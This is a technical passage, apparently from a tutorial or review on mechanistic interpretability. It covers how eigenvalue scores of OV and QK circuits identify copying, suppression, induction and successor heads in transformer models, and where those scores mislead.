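| 410M, L12H12 | 0.062, −0.005 | 0.722, −0.25 | 0.336, −2.10 |
| 1B, L11H0 | 0.014, −0.03 | Not given | 0.527, −7.27 |

The suppression heads are almost inactive when the models perform worst. To test whether this inactivity contributes to the poor performance, Dahiya and Blondin moved each head's fully trained weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. This closed 35% to 68% of the gap in logit difference between the early and fully trained models.

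A small projection can mean either that the head doesn't attend to the name or that its OV circuit doesn't yet suppress it. Results from the 410M model suggest that the QK and OV circuits can develop separately. At the next checkpoint, L12H12 attended to the name more than twice as strongly as it does after training, but its projection was only about an eighth as large. Computing the eigenvalue score at each checkpoint would show directly when the OV circuit becomes negative.

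This order of events fits the naive-copying theory, but it does not rule out the overconfidence theory, because a model must copy before it can be overconfident about copying. Dahiya and Blondin cannot explain why copying comes first. The training data could determine the order, but testing this would require changing the data or intervening in training.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* finds that name movers emerge in Pythia between about 2 and 8 billion training tokens, and that copy suppression heads emerge over the same period at varying speeds. The 160M model reaches its low point after about 4 billion tokens, so the order that Dahiya and Blondin found falls within this period. A head's original purpose may be hard to recover even after training because, as McDougall and colleagues warn, the reason a head forms need not be the main way it later reduces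 the loss.

### Suppression heads in other models

Dahiya and Blondin also studied two GPT-2 models that differ only in their training runs, and found that different heads were suppression heads in each. L10H7 is a suppression head in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, but the same head may not be one in another model, even with the same architecture, so we have to run the scan again for each model.

The effect of suppression heads on a task can also differ between models. In GPT-2 Small, they suppress the correct name. In Pythia, according to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, they help by suppressing the wrong one. Both names are already strongly predicted before these heads act, and the heads suppress the one that occurs more often. A head that improves a model's answers can therefore have a strongly negative score.

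McDougall and colleagues searched GPT-2 Medium for heads that attend to tokens the model already predicts. The two clearest cases were among the three heads that most strongly opposed the correct answer in the name task. The search tests the QK circuit, so it doesn't show what the heads' OV matrices look like. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models.

In Llama 2, the clearest suppression heads on web text are L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads have much smaller direct effects on the logits than the suppression heads in smaller models. They suggest that models with more heads spread suppression across them. In the name task, the Llama 2 models had no clear division between heads that support the answer and heads that oppose it.

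The eigenvalue score ignores size, so a weak suppression head in a large model can score as low as L10H7. *All's fair in love and love* mentions repeatedly finding heads in Llama models whose W_OV had mostly negative eigenvalues. But when the researchers projected the outputs of heads in larger models onto the unembedding vectors, none suppressed as cleanly as L10H7. Negative eigenvalues of W_OV show that a head tends to write the reverse of what it reads, which need not be a prediction about the next token. Some of these heads may instead erase what earlier layers wrote.

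*A balloon effect* (2026) describes heads in newer Qwen and Llama models that oppose an answer but get at most 2% of their effect from the answer word in the prompt. Another reason for caution is that a scan based on M could miss these heads, because M describes only what a head does with the token it attends to.

A scan can also pick out heads that mainly do something other than suppress the tokens they attend to. The LessWrong post *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* examines heads that raise the logit of a word's opposite. In L9H1 of Pythia-1B, the largest eigenvalues have negative real parts, and antonym heads in the other models studied are similar.

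For example, suppose that attending to " hot" raises " cold" by 1, attending to " cold" raises " hot" by 1, and the head has no other effects. With only these two tokens in the vocabulary, centring gives the matrix [[−0.5, 0.5], [0.5, −0.5]], with eigenvalues −1 and 0 and a score of −1. The head makes the attended token less likely, but only by promoting its opposite. To distinguish such a head from L10H7, we need to look at the outputs it raises most as well as those it lowers.

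## Testing for token matching in the query-key circuit

An induction head has to find the right position to copy from, and a suppression head can only lower the logit of a token it attends to. The eigenvalue score of M measures only what a head does once it attends to a token. We can test where it attends by computing a similar score for the QK circuit. This score indicates whether a head attends to tokens that match a given token, but we have to decide in advance what the head might be matching, and a wrong choice can make a perfect matching head score zero.

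### Matching in the first layer

Leaving position aside, a first-layer head reads only token embeddings. Its attention scores, before scaling, are the entries of

N = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

Row i of N holds the scores for token i as the query with every possible key token. The diagonal entry is the score when the key is the same token as the query.

The eigenvalues have much the same interpretation as those of M. If an eigenvector contrasts two groups of tokens and its eigenvalue is positive, queries from each group score higher with keys from their own group than with keys from the other. Mostly positive eigenvalues therefore suggest that tokens attend to copies of themselves or to similar tokens. A head that attends to earlier copies of the current token is called a duplicate-token head.

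A copying head can have a QK score near zero. In the one-layer model, a head attends from "looks" to "perfect" and copies "perfect", but this attention comes from an off-diagonal entry of N. N also omits everything that depends on position. Elhage and colleagues found a few heads in their one-layer models that mainly prefer certain relative positions, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one. We would learn little about such a head from the score of N.

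### Why we centre over keys

The softmax in attention runs over keys, so adding a constant to all of one query's attention scores doesn't change where that query attends. But as with M, it can change the eigenvalues and even the sign of the eigenvalue score.

To remove its effect, we subtract each row's mean, which is equivalent to centring the key vectors over the vocabulary. For M we subtract each column's mean instead, because the logit softmax runs over output tokens.

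As a side effect of centring, adding a constant to a whole column also leaves the centred score unchanged. If P is the matrix that subtracts the mean, NP has centred rows and PN has centred columns, and by the swapping identity they have the same non-zero eigenvalues. A constant added to a column raises one key's score for every query, so unlike a constant added to a row, it changes where the head attends.

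For example, if N = [[1, 4], [0, 5]] and each token appears once in the text, the first token puts about 95% of its attention on the second. The centred score is still 1, because each key gets a higher score from its own token than from the other one. Both queries put most of their attention on the second token. In GPT-2, the constant offset that a head adds to its queries can have this effect, and the offset doesn't change the centred score.

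The rank of each diagonal entry within its row is therefore worth checking, which is the QK version of the top-k test. In the example, only one of the two diagonal entries ranks first. Elhage and colleagues point out that QK weights are not comparable between queries and have no obviously correct normalisation. Ranking within rows also avoids this problem, whereas the trace adds entries from different rows, so a few queries with large scores can dominate it.

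### The K-composition term

In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat" because the token before "sat" is also "cat". A previous-token head has written that earlier token into the residual stream at "sat". N doesn't test for this match, because it compares "cat" with "sat" itself. We can derive the matrix that tests for it in four steps.

1. Suppose the previous-token head puts all its attention on the preceding position. At position j it then writes W_OV(prev) W_E t_(j−1), where W_OV(prev) is its OV circuit.
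2. The induction head reads this vector as part of its key input at position j.
3. At the current position i, part of its query input is the embedding W_E t_i.
4. The attention score is the query input times W_QK times the key input, so these two parts contribute

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV(prev) W_E) t_(j−1)

The matrix in brackets is the K-composition term. Its rows correspond to the current token, and its columns to the token before the one the head might attend to. A large diagonal entry means that the head gives a position a high score if the token before that position is the same as the current token, which is prefix matching.

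In an induction head, this matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, but neither of the two circuits in it needs to have any. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, one for a position's own token and one for the token before it. The previous-token head moves the first entry to the second slot of the next position, and the induction head compares the first entry of the query with the second entry of the key:

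| Matrix | Value | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| W_OV(prev) | [[0, 0], [1, 0]] | 0, 0 |
| W_QK | [[0, 1], [0, 0]] | 0, 0 |
| W_QK W_OV(prev) | [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | 1, 0 |

Taken separately, the circuits have no non-zero eigenvalues and therefore no score, but their product matches tokens perfectly.

Trained models appear to work in a similar way. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research writes that in two-layer attention-only models, the previous-token head copies information into a new subspace, and the induction head's QK circuit maps it back to the usual token embedding. K-composition with the previous-token head dominates that QK circuit.

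Redwood also measured how much of each head's attention this account explains. They replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the change in loss with the change from removing the head. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact one-token matches recovered about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The term for a single previous-token head therefore describes most of the induction head's useful attention.

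#### Choosing the earlier head

In GPT-2 Small, L4H11 is a natural choice for the earlier head when we test the induction head L5H5. If we don't know which heads in a model are previous-token heads, we can compute the term for every earlier head. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 Small has 132 earlier heads, so we should expect some high scores by chance. If random scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, as we estimated for a product of two random matrices, the largest of 132 would be about 0.08.

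We also need to know where the earlier head attends. If it attends to the current position instead of the previous one, a positive score means the later head matches identical tokens, not prefixes.

If a circuit search links an induction head to one earlier head, links to other earlier heads may also be worth testing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D ... A B C". Searches on common and rare tokens found different connections between components, and so did repeated searches on tokens of similar frequency. Yet the circuits were largely interchangeable. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

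An induction head can also work without the K-composition term, so a low score for that term does not rule one out. Elhage and colleagues point out that this can happen in models that keep position vectors in the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. An earlier head can find the first "cat" and copy its position to the second "cat". The later head can then use that position in its query to attend to the token after the first "cat".

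### The plane of QK and OV scores

Elhage and colleagues used both scores to check their account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. They had already seen the heads attend to the expected tokens on repeated random sequences. If their account was right, each induction head should have a K-composition term that matches tokens and an OV circuit that copies them. They plotted the heads by QK score and OV score, and all the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both scores are high.

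They also raise the objection that this result might be circular, because they originally singled out these heads for their large K-composition and the QK score measures a property of the same term. They reply that a large term need not be positive. They also had no prior reason to expect all the OV circuits to be positive.

If we replace a head's W_Q with −W_Q, the K-composition term keeps its size, but all its eigenvalues change sign. Selecting heads by size alone therefore wouldn't distinguish those that attend more to matching positions from those that attend less to them.

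The bug in their library slightly strengthens the objection, because the library had computed the size of a product such as W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ, with W_O and W_V from the earlier head. Apart from the embeddings, this is the same small matrix that gives the eigenvalues, so the original diagram favoured heads that could have large eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram responded especially strongly to induction heads. The reply still holds, because the size of this matrix doesn't determine the sign of its eigenvalues either.

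The plane of the two scores is less useful for finding induction heads in a new model. The result shows that known induction heads in one small model have high scores, but not that heads with high scores are induction heads, which a search would have to assume. An induction head also depends on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, and the two scores do not test for one.

### The query may represent a prediction

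So far, the query has represented the current token. By layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, the residual stream also contains the model's prediction of the next token, and a head can build its query from that instead. In "All's fair in love and", L10H7 attends from "and" to "love" because the model is predicting "love".

McDougall and colleagues tested for token matching from the weights, using unembedding vectors as queries and effective embeddings as keys. If E is the matrix of effective embeddings, the full matrix is W_U W_QK E. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row, compared with 0.002% expected by chance.

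GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so L10H7 could produce this result by matching any two similar vectors, whether they represent a current token or a predicted one. To check, McDougall and colleagues used effective embeddings for both queries and keys. The diagonal entries then ranked much lower in their rows, which suggests that L10H7 specifically matches predictions to tokens in the text.

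Wang and colleagues identified L3H0 as a duplicate-token head in their study of the name task. Such a head compares the current token with earlier ones, so it should show the reverse pattern, with strong matching when the queries and keys are both effective embeddings and weaker matching when the queries are unembedding vectors.

McDougall and colleagues report ranks for the QK circuit, not eigenvalues. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens. After centring over keys, the largest entry in a row must be positive unless all the entries are equal, so at least that share of the terms in the trace should be positive. L10H7 therefore very likely has a positive QK score with unembedding queries. We expect its OV score to be negative, which would put it in a different corner of the plane from the induction heads.

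Matching unembedding vectors is an idealised test, because a real query contains much more than one predicted token. McDougall and colleagues warn that the setup doesn't fully represent how L10H7 works. When they kept only the part of each query along the unembedding vectors of tokens in the text, they preserved less of the head's effect than with the ablation described earlier. The 95.72% result shows that L10H7 can recognise a prediction in this form, but the head may also use other information.

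The transformer that Bhargav and Gu trained on numerical sequences contains a similar head. In the last layer, the OV circuits resemble negative identity matrices, and the QK circuit of the head they examined resembles a positive identity matrix. By this layer, the residual stream already approximates the correct next term, so the head attends to earlier vectors that resemble the model's prediction and subtracts them.

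In other models, the query may come from a neighbouring token. A masked diffusion language model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. A hidden position has no current token to match, so an induction head needs a different query. According to *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), first-layer heads write a neighbouring token into the residual stream at both the hidden position and the source position, and the induction head matches the two. Some induction heads match the preceding token and others the following one. The matrix for heads that match the preceding token contains W_OV(prev) twice, once for the query and once for the key.

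We can test each of these hypotheses with a small matrix. In the table below, E stands for the chosen input vectors. We get the third column by moving factors from one end of the product to the other, as in the calculation for M.

| What the head may match | Full matrix | 64 × 64 matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Current token with source token | Eᵀ W_QK E | W_K E Eᵀ W_Qᵀ |
| Current token with the token before the source | Eᵀ W_QK W_OV(prev) E | W_K W_OV(prev) E Eᵀ W_Qᵀ |
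| Predicted token with source token | W_U W_QK E | W_K E W_U W_Qᵀ |
| Token before a hidden position with the token before the source | Eᵀ W_OV(prev)ᵀ W_QK W_OV(prev) E | W_K W_OV(prev) E Eᵀ W_OV(prev)ᵀ W_Qᵀ |

We fold the normalisation gains into W_Q and W_K as we did for W_V, and centre the rightmost E in each full matrix over the vocabulary. In GPT-2, if E is W_E, the matrices for the current token and the predicted token are the same apart from the gains of the final normalisation. The test can then hardly distinguish a duplicate-token head from a head like L10H7, so the effective embedding matters even more here than for M.

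### A head that attends to related tokens but not to itself

L1H5 in GPT-2 Small attends from "cat" to "dog" and from "red" to "green" and "blue", but it gives little attention to other copies of the current token. From "red", it also gives little attention to variants such as "Red" and "RED". If the text contains no related token, it attends to the first position. Removing the position vectors or the output of the first attention layer has almost no effect on this pattern, so we can study it with a matrix like N. Here, the input vectors are the sum of each token's embedding and its effective embedding.

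We might expect such a head to have a negative QK score, but it need not. L1H5 gives its highest scores to related tokens, lower scores to copies of the same token, and the lowest to unrelated tokens. An invented head with two animals and two colours follows the same order:

| Query | Key "cat" | Key "dog" | Key "red" | Key "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| "dog" | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
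| "red" | −2 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| "blue" | −2 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

If each of the four words appears once in the text, "cat" puts about 87% of its attention on "dog" and 12% on itself. The eigenvalues are 8, −2, −2 and 0, so the score is 4/12, or 0.33. The eigenvalue 8 belongs to the contrast between animals and colours, and each −2 belongs to a contrast within a group, such as "cat" against "dog". The positive score reflects matching by category. No token attends most to itself, which a rank test shows because every diagonal entry comes second in its row.

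The negative eigenvalues explain how a head can avoid identical tokens while attending to similar ones. A token's score with itself depends only on the symmetric part of W_QK, which is the average of W_QK and its transpose. For an input vector x, this score is

xᵀ W_QK x = Σ λ_k (p_k · x)²

where λ_k and p_k are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the symmetric part. Each negative eigenvalue lowers the score of any token whose vector has a component along p_k. Shrinking the negative eigenvalues of L1H5 makes its tokens attend more to themselves, while they continue to attend to related tokens.

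However, negative eigenvalues in the symmetric part are not by themselves evidence of this behaviour. If a head's 64 query directions and 64 key directions are all linearly independent, the symmetric part has exactly 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, even in an ordinary duplicate-token head. Shrinking the negative eigenvalues raises the self-scores in any head, so the more informative result is that L1H5 keeps attending to related tokens.

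### Rotary positions and query-key normalisation

Many newer models use rotary position encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The score then depends on the distance d between the two positions, and N becomes a different matrix at each distance:

N_d = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ R_d W_K W_E

R_d rotates pairs of coordinates in the head's query-key space, each pair at its own speed. If a head has only one such pair, and its 2 × 2 matrix W_K W_E W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ is a positive multiple of the identity, its score at distance 0 is 1. If the pair turns by an angle θ per position, the eigenvalues at distance d are complex conjugates with angles ±dθ, and the score is cos(dθ). The score falls to 0 after a quarter turn and to −1 after a half turn.

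In the usual setup, the fastest pair turns by one radian per position, so its contribution changes sign within a few tokens. The slowest pairs hardly turn over hundreds of tokens. A head that matches tokens across long distances therefore has to rely on slow pairs, and a score computed without R_d can be misleading. We should instead compute the score at several distances, multiplying each small matrix in the earlier table by R_d on the right. For the K-composition term, d is the distance to the position that the head attends to, not to the token before it.

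Pythia models rotate only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the other dimensions contribute equally at every distance. Elhage and colleagues kept the comparison between tokens independent of distance in their own models by adding position vectors just before computing queries and keys.

Some models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, also normalise queries and keys before taking their dot product. Rescaling a query makes its attention sharper or flatter but doesn't change the order of its scores. Rescaling the keys multiplies each column of N by a different positive number, which can change both that order and the sign of the trace.

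If the input vectors represent single tokens, we can reproduce this exactly by normalising each token's query and key before multiplying them. This method is not exact for the K-composition term, because a key's length depends on everything the head reads at that position, not only on what the previous-token head wrote.

### What two recent papers infer from QK eigenvalues

Adhikari reports QK scores of −0.06 and −0.65 for the two heads of the one-layer model that picks out the unrepeated name. The head that scores −0.65 has a real eigenvalue of about −17.5, which Adhikari interprets as strong inhibition of attention to some tokens.

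These scores are difficult to interpret because most of N does not affect the model's answer. The model answers at a special marker that ends the prompt, and the training loss counts only that position. With a single layer, only attention from the marker can affect the answer. This attention depends on one of N's eight rows, which correspond to the model's eight tokens. The score for attention from one "John" to another lies on the diagonal and counts towards the trace, but it never affects the answer.

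N also leaves out position, which both heads rely on. When Adhikari gave every name the same averaged embedding, the head that scored −0.06 kept the same attention pattern, so it finds the names by their positions. The OV spectra, which indicated copying in one head and a mixture of copying and suppression in the other, are better evidence. The heads do attend to the names, so the columns of M for those names directly affect the answer.

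Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, and removed the first layer's output from the second head's queries, keys or values in turn. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. In this model, a test that included only the K-composition term would miss the most important connection between the layers. The task does not require induction, so the result does not contradict the account of induction heads.

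In *Neural ODE Transformers*, Tong, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) go further and infer induction heads from eigenvalues. In their model, each layer's weights are a continuous function of depth, so the eigenvalues change smoothly from layer to layer. They found positive eigenvalues in both the QK and OV circuits near the output, and concluded that induction heads are "highly probable" in the last layer.

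The eigenvalues they used come from W_QK alone, without the embeddings or a previous-token head, so they do not support this conclusion. As the two-slot example showed, an ideal induction head can have a W_QK with no positive eigenvalues. A head with positive eigenvalues in both W_QK and W_OV would more naturally attend to earlier copies of the current token and copy that token again, whereas an induction head should copy the token that followed it.

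The eigenvalues of W_QK also depend on how the model scales its residual stream. Suppose a model without layer normalisation has a head whose W_QK has 1 and −2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives a score of −0.33. We can halve the first coordinate wherever the model writes it and double the weights that read it, without changing any output. W_QK reads this coordinate twice, once for the query and once for the key, so the entry 1 becomes 4 and the score becomes 0.33. W_OV reads the coordinate once and writes it once, so its eigenvalues stay the same. N includes the embeddings and does not change under this rescaling, so using it removes the ambiguity.

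Tong and colleagues also take a wide range of QK eigenvalues as a sign of sharper attention. They argue that for random inputs with independent standard Gaussian entries, the variance of the attention scores equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of W_QK. The correct value is the sum of the squared singular values, which is the squared Frobenius norm. The two sums are equal for symmetric matrices but not in general. In the two-slot example, both eigenvalues of W_QK are zero, but the variance is 1.

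## When the score misdescribes the matrix

M's eigenvalue score can be misleading even if M describes a head exactly. The score combines up to 64 eigenvalues into one number and leaves out their eigenvectors, how often each token occurs, and how strongly the head acts.

### Eigenvectors that are nearly parallel

Suppose a head acts on two tokens and has the matrix

M = [[−1, −2], [3, 4]]

Suppose a head's matrix over two tokens is [[−1, −2], [3, 4]], where each column gives the logit changes from attending to one token. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so its score is 1, the same as a perfect copier's. Yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the second token's by 3.

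The eigenvectors are (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1, and (2, −3), with eigenvalue 2. They are only about 11 degrees apart, so we can build the first token from them only by subtracting one from a multiple of the other:

(1, 0) = 3 (1, −1) − (2, −3)

M leaves the first term unchanged and doubles the second, so the result is 3 (1, −1) − 2 (2, −3) = (−1, 3). Each term keeps its direction, but their difference does not. Elhage and colleagues treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof, because the eigenvectors may not be orthogonal.

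Centring M gives [[−2, −3], [2, 3]], which still scores 1 and still favours the second token. In this case, the cause is a constant push towards the second token, whichever token the head attends to. Subtracting each row's mean removes the push and leaves [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]], an ordinary copying matrix. With three or more tokens, the problem can remain even after we centre both rows and columns:

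| | Attends to A | Attends to B | Attends to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in A | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Change in B | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Change in C | 2 | −5 | 3 |

The eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0, so the score is 1, but attending to A lowers A's logit and raises C's.

A matrix M is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, or equivalently if M Mᵀ = Mᵀ M. Symmetric matrices and the cyclic shift are normal. If M is normal and its eigenvalues are all real and nonnegative, M is symmetric and no token can lower its own logit. *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) wrongly concludes that an OV matrix is symmetric because its eigenvalues are real and positive. Both of the earlier example matrices have real, positive eigenvalues but are not symmetric.

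Non-normality also makes individual eigenvalues more sensitive to changes in the matrix's entries. If we change the −2 in the two-token matrix to −1, the eigenvalues move from 1 and 2 to about −0.3 and 3.3. In a normal matrix, a change of 1 in one entry cannot move any eigenvalue by more than 1. The score falls only from 1 to 0.83, because the trace stays the same, but the number of positive eigenvalues drops from two to one. This is a reason to prefer the score to a count of positive real eigenvalues. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the 2021 test as such a count.

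### Measuring non-normality

To measure non-normality, we can compare the eigenvalues with the singular values. The singular value decomposition writes M as a sum of separate read-and-write steps:

M = Σ σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Here v_k is a weighted set of tokens that the head reads, u_k is the change in the logits that it writes in response, and the singular value σ_k is the strength of the step. The v_k are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u_k. The quantity

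1 − Σ |λ|² / Σ σ²

is zero for a normal matrix and approaches 1 as the matrix becomes less normal. It is 0.83 for the three-token matrix. The same quantity comes from the Schur decomposition, which uses perpendicular directions to turn a matrix into a triangular one with the eigenvalues on its diagonal. The entries off the diagonal contain the non-normal part. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) uses this decomposition to study QK circuits.

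High non-normality is not necessarily learned. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) points out that attention patterns are non-normal simply because a position cannot attend to later ones, and therefore argues for comparing trained patterns with random ones that have the same restriction.

Low rank has a similar effect on OV circuits. The directions a random head reads from are almost perpendicular to those it writes to, so its eigenvalues are much smaller than its singular values. For random weights with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small, we estimate that W_OV has a non-normality of about 1 − 64/(2 × 768), or 0.96, compared with about 0.5 for a random square matrix of full rank. A trained head with a value of 0.9 would therefore be more normal than a random head of the same dimensions.

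A second measure relates more directly to copying. The trace of M equals Σ σ_k (u_k · v_k), so each step adds to the trace if the head writes in the direction it reads. Dividing by the sum of the singular values gives an alignment ratio:

r = Σ λ / Σ σ

For a normal matrix, the singular values are the magnitudes of the eigenvalues, so r equals the score. Otherwise r is closer to zero, unless the trace is zero. The three-token matrix has a score of 1, but its singular values add up to 8, so r is 4/8 = 0.5. We can compute both measures from the two thin factors of M:

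```
A = U @ W_O                         # 50,257 x 64
B = V @ E                           # 64 x 50,257
B = B - (mean of each row of B)     # centre the source tokens too
R_A = triangular factor of QR(A)
R_B = triangular factor of QR(transpose(B))
sv = singular values of R_A @ transpose(R_B)
r = trace(B @ A) / sum(sv)
non_normality = 1 - sum(abs(eigs)**2) / sum(sv**2)
```

Centring the source tokens makes no difference to the eigenvalues, but it does change the singular values.

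The symmetric part of M, (M + Mᵀ)/2, can also show that the score is misleading. It has the same diagonal as M, and if none of its eigenvalues is negative, no token or weighted set of tokens can lower itself. The symmetric part of the three-token matrix has eigenvalues of about 5.6, −1.6 and 0. In a real head, however, low rank normally produces as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, as we saw for the QK circuit. We therefore compare their sizes by computing an eigenvalue score for the symmetric part too, which is 0.55 in this example.

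These measures show that a matrix could make some tokens lower their own logits without the score revealing it. The diagonal entries show whether this happens. In Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model, those entries were mostly positive, so the problem was not widespread there.

### Common tokens that behave differently from rare ones

A head can copy most of its vocabulary and still suppress most of the tokens it meets in text. Suppose M is diagonal, with 55 tokens that raise their own logit by 1 and five that lower it by 3. The score is (55 − 15)/(55 + 15), or 0.57, and centring hardly changes it. If the five tokens make up 60% of the text, the average self-effect is

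0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−3) = −1.4

This concern is realistic because a few function words and punctuation marks make up much of ordinary English text. L10H7 is a mild example, since function words are among the tokens it suppresses least.

To correct for this, we multiply column j of M by f_j, the share of token j in a large sample of text, before taking the eigenvalues. Their sum is then the average self-effect weighted by frequency. In the 60-token example, the weighted score is −1.4/2.2, or −0.64. The centring should use the same weights, because a token gains probability only if its logit rises more than those of the other likely tokens. With A and B from the code above, we need two more lines:

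```
A_f = A - f @ A          # subtract the weighted mean row
S_f = (B * f) @ A_f      # 64 x 64; take the score of this matrix
```

With weighted centring, the example scores −0.60.

The weighted score has the opposite weakness, because a handful of tokens such as " the" and the comma dominate it, although copying a name may matter more to a prediction. If the two scores have different signs, we should report both and examine the diagonal separately for common and rare tokens. Text frequency is also just a proxy for how much attention the head gives each token, which we can measure only by running the model.

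Effects can cancel even without a difference in frequency. In *An induction head in disguise*, for example, one head copies "(" but suppresses ")". A score near zero therefore doesn't show that a head does little. In the QK score of −0.06, a large negative eigenvalue nearly cancels a complex pair with positive real parts, though Adhikari calls that head's attention behaviour "relatively neutral". Plotting the eigenvalues distinguishes such a head from one whose eigenvalues are all small.

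### Weak heads with high scores

Because the score ignores the size of M, the matrices 2I and 0.001I both score 1. Attending to a token multiplies its odds by e² (about 7.4) with 2I, but by only 1.001 with 0.001I.

We can detect such a head by dividing the trace by the vocabulary size, which gives the average change in a token's own logit. This average can also be small when strong positive and negative effects cancel, so we also check the singular values. If they are all small compared with those of other heads in the model, the head has little direct effect on any token's logit.

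A head can also be strong for some tokens and weak for others. To find the tokens on which a head acts most, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* uses the ratio

‖W_OV e_t‖ / ‖e_t‖

where e_t is the embedding of token t. This is the length of what the head writes for the token, relative to the length of what it reads. The paper prefers this ratio to searching M for its largest entries, because tokens with long embeddings produce large entries whatever the head does, and the largest entries may all come from a few tokens. The choice makes a big difference. In GPT-2 XL, the token pairs found by the two methods had an average overlap of only 1%, measured as the share of all pairs found that both methods found.

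### Successor heads

Some heads, called successor heads, promote the next item in an ordered sequence instead of copying the token they attend to. Attending to " Monday" raises the logit of " Tuesday", and attending to " January" raises the logit of " February".

The best-studied example in GPT-2 Small is L9H1. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues gave the model seven prompts of the form "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". They projected each head's output onto the unembedding and compared the logits of the seven days. Only L9H1 ranked the correct next day first for every prompt, so in a table of days by prompts, its largest values lie one step off the diagonal. Other heads copied the day in the prompt. Taken alone, L6H9's output gave that day an average probability of 0.81, and L10H3's gave it 0.59.

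To see how much context these heads need, Gould and colleagues fed L9H1 and L10H3 only the output of the first layer, with its attention heads switched off, and made both heads attend to the day. The heads' combined output failed on only two of the seven prompts, once because L10H3 copied too strongly and once because the top prediction was "Tuesday" without its leading space. So the mapping seems to lie largely in the OV weights, and M with the effective embedding should contain it.

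For the seven days of the week alone, an ideal successor head is a cyclic shift, whose eigenvalues sum to zero. For a sequence that ends, such as the numbers from "one" to "ten", all the eigenvalues are zero before centring, although nine of the ten singular values are 1. In both cases, the head has a strong effect that shows in the singular values but not in the sum of the eigenvalues.

We would therefore expect tokens in sequences such as days, months and numbers to contribute almost nothing to a successor head's score. Gould and colleagues measured logits and probabilities, not eigenvalues, but the colour maps in TransformerLens's demo notebook include a score for L9H1. A score far from zero would not contradict their findings, because these tokens are a small part of the vocabulary and the score also depends on what the head does with every other token.

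A mixture of succession and copying is harder to recognise. Suppose attending to a day raises the next day's logit by 1 and its own by 0.5. The centred score for the seven days is 0.34, which suggests moderate copying, although the head mainly predicts the next day. The alignment ratio doesn't reveal the problem, because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and the ratio is therefore also 0.34. The top-k test reveals it, because attending to a day never raises that day's own logit most.

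We can also test for succession directly. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) adapts the top-five test that Wang and colleagues used for names. Its successor score is the share of cases in which the next number has one of the five highest logits.

### Copying grammar instead of tokens

For heads that copy gender, number or tense, whether the score is accurate depends on what copying means. In the earlier pronoun example, attending to " he" raises " he" and " him" equally, and the score is 1. That is correct if copying means passing on masculine gender, but misleading if it means repeating the word.

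The score can also be 1 when a head hardly repeats anything. The following invented head reads whether a noun is singular or plural and promotes the matching verb:

| | Attends to " dog" | Attends to " dogs" | Attends to " is" | Attends to " are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in " dog" | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Change in " dogs" | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Change in " is" | 1 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
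| Change in " are" | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Attending to " dog" raises " is" by 1 and " dog" by only 0.1. The columns of M are all multiples of one another, so M has only one non-zero eigenvalue, 0.4, and the score is 1. If attending to " dog" lowered " dog" by 0.2 instead, with the rest of the first two rows changed in proportion, the eigenvalue would be −0.2 and the score −1, but the head would still make verbs agree with nouns. The alignment ratio is only 0.2 for the matrix in the table, which shows the problem.

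Elhage and colleagues count the copying of grammatical features as copying in a meaningful sense, which seems right when the question is what information a head passes on. A claim that a head repeats words needs more evidence. One check is to compare each diagonal entry with the average entry in the same column for other tokens of the same kind, such as other masculine pronouns or other singular nouns. The difference is about zero if the head copies only the feature, as it is for the pronoun head, and positive if the head also copies the word.

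*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* points out that a model answering a question about a document often has to use a passage that shares no words with the question. According to the paper, existing methods for finding the heads responsible rely on where heads attend while the model copies text literally, so they do not capture what the heads pass on through their OV circuits. The eigenvalue score is computed from the OV circuit, but it could still miss a head that reads one word and promotes another with a related meaning.

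### What singular vectors show

Reading the tokens with the largest weights in the singular vectors u_k and v_k is a common alternative to the eigenvalue test. It can reveal mappings such as nouns to verbs, because a singular vector pair, unlike an eigenvector, can have different tokens on each side.

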